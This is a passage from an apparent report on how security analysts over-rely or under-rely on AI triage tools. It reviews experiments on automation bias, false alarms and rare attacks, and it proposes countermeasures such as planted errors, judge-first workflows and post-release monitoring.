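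Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, but results varied greatly between experiments, and most used tasks and participants unlike those in a SOC. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task, and their average result was positive but far from conclusive. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that a human check does not always help, but weak evidence about how a SOC that divides the work well would perform.

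Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, found that people did better with a language model than alone in two security tasks. In the study, 34 people judged emails and 24 judged network traffic. They worked alone first and then with the model, except for some of the email group, who used the model first. No one in the traffic group was a professional analyst.

| Task | Model alone (F1) | People alone (F1) | Together (F1) |
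|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Network intrusions | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

These scores rest on only six emails and four traffic samples, so the model's own score on intrusions comes from finding one of two. Everyone in the intrusion group worked alone first, so some of the improvement with the model could be practice. The researchers also counted how people responded to the model's advice. In each task, people changed a wrong answer to the model's right one 14 times. They changed a right answer to the model's wrong one 3 times with emails and 5 times with traffic, and ignored correct advice 8 times with emails and 6 times with traffic. Only about 13% of the model's 48 responses on traffic, or roughly 6, were wrong, so people apparently followed it nearly every time it was wrong.

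Microsoft's trials of Security Copilot, a language-model assistant for security staff, are better known but address a narrower question. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024), outside participants summarised incidents, analysed scripts, wrote reports and chose responses. Analysts new to the career were 44% more accurate and 26% faster with the assistant, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate*. Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment* describes a trial with 147 experienced professionals, who were only 7% more accurate and 22% faster, according to Futurum Group's *Microsoft Copilot for Security Increases the Efficacy of Security*. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) reports that accuracy was 34.53%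 higher and tasks took 29.79% less time.

Random assignment makes these comparisons much stronger evidence than customer testimonials. But they compare people who have the assistant with people who don't, so they can't show whether people catch its mistakes or would get better results by letting it work alone. The vendor also ran them, although Microsoft (2026) cites "independent randomized controlled studies" for its phishing agent, including a 77% gain in accuracy that matches Bono's paper. A buyer should ask for the data or repeat the trial with its own analysts.

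### Why people rely on a tool too much or too little

Security staff have begun to worry about over-reliance. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), 25 SOC practitioners described a shift in concern from false positives to attacks they might miss as they delegate more to language models.

Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, where they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the tool didn't flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a review of medical decision aids, which found that how often people follow wrong advice depends partly on how the advice is presented and how much effort it takes to verify. In an experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants checking labels were less likely to correct an AI's mistake if the correction took extra work, or if they already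 had a favourable view of AI. A SOC dashboard that closes an alert with one click but requires a form to reopen it gives analysts the same incentive to leave mistakes uncorrected.

Anchoring is a pull towards the first answer a person sees, and it can shift a judgement without reversing it. An analyst who would have put the chance of an attack at 30% might say 10% after seeing the tool's 2%. A test that records only a verdict of malicious or benign won't detect this shift, so the team should ask analysts for a probability on some test cases.

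In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their minds 67 times about whether a sample was above a 25% threshold. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one. Time pressure didn't change how often wrong advice overturned a right answer (about 7% of assessments), but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The researchers had too little data to test this formally, so for a busy SOC it is a risk to check.

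Fatigue is harder to study in short experiments. People usually get faster during a session, which could mean that they are learning or that they have stopped looking carefully. Planting errors at different hours of a shift would help separate the two, because learning should increase the share of errors that analysts catch and fatigue should reduce it.

Under-reliance often begins with false alarms. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) summarises earlier experiments in which people who learned that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time followed it about that often. When they could not check individual alarms, they tended to follow all of them or ignore all of them. An analyst who ignores a noisy tool may be making a sensible choice to save time, but will also ignore its correct alarms.

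### Rare attacks and frequent false alarms

Layman and Roden tested how false alarms affected 51 people, mostly recruited through computing courses and mailing lists at a university. Each person judged 50 simulated alarms about "impossible travel", in which someone logs in from two cities without enough time between logins to travel from one to the other. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other.

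| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real attacks escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Share of escalations that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time for all alarms | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Precision falls as the share of false alarms rises, even if analysts behave identically, so the drop in precision doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that a lower false-alarm rate would make analysts substantially more accurate. If the first group's typical hit rate and false-escalation rate had stayed the same, precision with 86% false alarms would have been only about 30% to 40%, close to what the second group achieved. The two groups also judged about the same share of alarms correctly, 75% and 76% on average.

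The extra time is better evidence of a burden. The second group took about 40% longer to judge the same number of alarms, perhaps because they saw too few real attacks to learn what one looked like. The experiment doesn't show whether false alarms cause missed attacks. The second group escalated a smaller share of attacks on average (69% against 78%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Each person in that group saw only seven attacks, so the experiment could have missed a real effect.

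People seem to get worse at finding attacks when attacks are much rarer. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people a simulated office job with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox", in which automation removes most of the attacks and people become more likely to miss the ones that remain. At 1%, each person received only three attacks, and the task was clerical work rather than investigation, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a SOC. The direction of the effect is still worrying because attacks in a real alert queue are often rarer than 1%.

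Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily solve this. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, individuals missed 51.1% of those images. Combining seven people's answers by majority vote made the miss rate slightly worse, because a vote amplifies any mistake that most people make. In blocks where cancerous cells were more common and individuals missed fewer than half, voting helped, as it usually does.

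Some reluctance to report a rare event is reasonable, but people don't automatically allow for the high cost of a missed attack.

### Countermeasures and their costs

Adding known attacks to the queue and telling analysts afterwards whether they were right is among the best-supported ways to reduce misses. Epping and colleagues tested this in a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the unlabelled images, but either 20% or 50% of the images that came with feedback. People in the 50% group missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. Asking people for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers also helped.

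Layman and Roden describe a similar result by Dutt and colleagues with simulated network alarms. People who trained on a set with 52% attacks later caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than people who trained on a set with 12%. A SOC could do something similar by giving analysts a short daily set of old cases, half of them attacks. This would take analysts' time and probably cause some extra false alarms, since balanced feedback makes people more willing to report attacks in general.

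The evidence is more mixed for asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is one of several "cognitive forcing" methods, which interrupt automatic agreement. *AI Watchdog* (2026) says these methods reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But it cites an experiment on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which all three of the methods tested failed. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI was easier than doing the task alone, which is a good reason to link directly to the evidence.

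In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to diagnose cases with a language model's opinion given either before or after they formed their own.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctor judges first | 82% |
| AI opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Overall, scores didn't differ significantly between doctors who saw the AI's answer first and doctors who judged first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. That makes sense if the AI is usually better than the doctor, because judging first encourages people to keep their own answer. The trial didn't plant errors, so it provides little evidence about cases where the AI is wrong. Doctors who judged first pasted their answer into the model, which then seemed to anchor on it despite instructions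 to reason independently. A SOC that has analysts judge first should therefore generate the tool's verdict before the tool can read the analyst's.

The 100-alert example shows how under-reliance can cancel the benefit of judging first. Suppose judging first reduces the number of wrong verdicts that analysts accept from 14 to 10, but also reduces the number of right ones they accept from 76 to 70. Over-reliance falls from 70% to 50%, but joint accuracy also falls, from 82% to 80%. The team may still prefer this if the four extra corrections catch missed attacks and the six extra rejections of right verdicts cause only needless investigations. If those six verdicts are instead correct warnings, judging first lowers accuracy and also misses more attacks. Judging first also requires a full investigation of each alert, so it suits high-severity cases and a random sample better than the whole queue.

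Delaying the verdict without asking for an answer takes less effort, but analysts may just wait. A 20-second delay on each of 109 alerts would add up to about 36 minutes a day and would also slow the response to a real attack. To make analysts look at the evidence, the card can show the evidence first and reveal the verdict when they open it, which adds work only for those who would have skipped it.

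Requiring analysts to give reasons is more useful for finding poor reviews than for preventing them. The exercise in which analysts gave correct verdicts with wrong explanations shows what reasons can reveal, but it didn't test whether writing them improved the verdicts. Busy analysts may paste in the tool's rationale, so it's better to ask for something the draft doesn't contain, such as which record would have changed the verdict. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) suggests that the wording matters. People checking an AI's plans for errors did better with an exercise about its assumptions than with one based on "what if" questions, but neither was significantly better than no exercise.

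Having a second analyst review a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the tool's verdict is an excellent way to measure over-reliance, but it catches few of the tool's misses unless the sample is large. At the rates seen in the phishing trial, analysts approve 46% of the tool's misses, and such a reviewer would catch at most 83% of those. If the team sends 10% of closed alerts for a second review, the share of misses that get through falls only from 46% to about 42%. Reviewing every closed alert would reduce it to about 8% but would require a second full investigation of each one. Even the 8% figure assumes that the two reviewers make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if they rely on the same logs.

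Rotating analysts between tasks has the weakest support of the five. It might relieve fatigue, but it can also move people away from the systems they know. Layman and Roden cite an experiment by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez in which knowledge of the specific network improved decisions more than general security expertise did. Rotating analysts between triage and other work on the same network is therefore safer than rotating them between customers. Short breaks may provide much of the same benefit, and a team can test both with planted errors.

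### What to monitor after release

A test before release shows how analysts treated one version of the tool under one set of conditions. After release, the team needs a few measures it can repeat every month or quarter.

| What to track | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| Planted misses that analysts approve | The rate rises well above the one at release |
| Verdicts on similar alerts with the tool shown and hidden | The gap widens, especially on harmless verdicts |
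| Overruled verdicts, split by type and by whether the analyst was right | Analysts stop correcting errors, or reject more right verdicts |
| Time and evidence opened before accepting | Both fall with no change in the kind of alert |
| Share of reviewed alerts that are attacks | It falls, so analysts see fewer real cases |

The team should decide in advance how large a change will trigger a retest. Suppose analysts approved 20% of planted misses at release, and the team plants 30 each quarter. Eleven or more approvals would be a reasonable trigger, because that many would occur in only about one quarter in forty if the approval rate had not changed. This trigger would detect a rise to 40% about 71% of the time. Planting only ten a quarter would take much less work, but the team could easily mistake chance variation for a real change or overlook a real one.

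A rising acceptance rate may mean that the tool has improved or that analysts have stopped checking its output. The team can use the planted misses and hidden verdicts to find out which, but only if analysts can't recognise the test cases, so it should replace them regularly.

Teams should retest, regardless of the current figures, after a new model or prompt, a different threshold for closing alerts, a change to the card or the queue order, the loss or addition of an important log, or a large intake of new analysts. A vendor can change a hosted model without any visible change to the dashboard, so the contract should require the vendor to give notice of model changes. If an analyst closed an alert on the tool's advice and it turns out to have been a real attack, the team should also retest on similar cases, because there may be many similar mistakes that nobody has found.

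An improvement in the tool is also a reason to retest. If a new version removes most of the false alarms, analysts may start to trust it more than it deserves. If it blocks most attacks before anyone sees them, analysts will get less practice at recognising the rest. In the 100-alert example, raising the tool's accuracy from 80% to 95% would leave only 5 wrong verdicts, but analysts who had started accepting every verdict would catch none of them.
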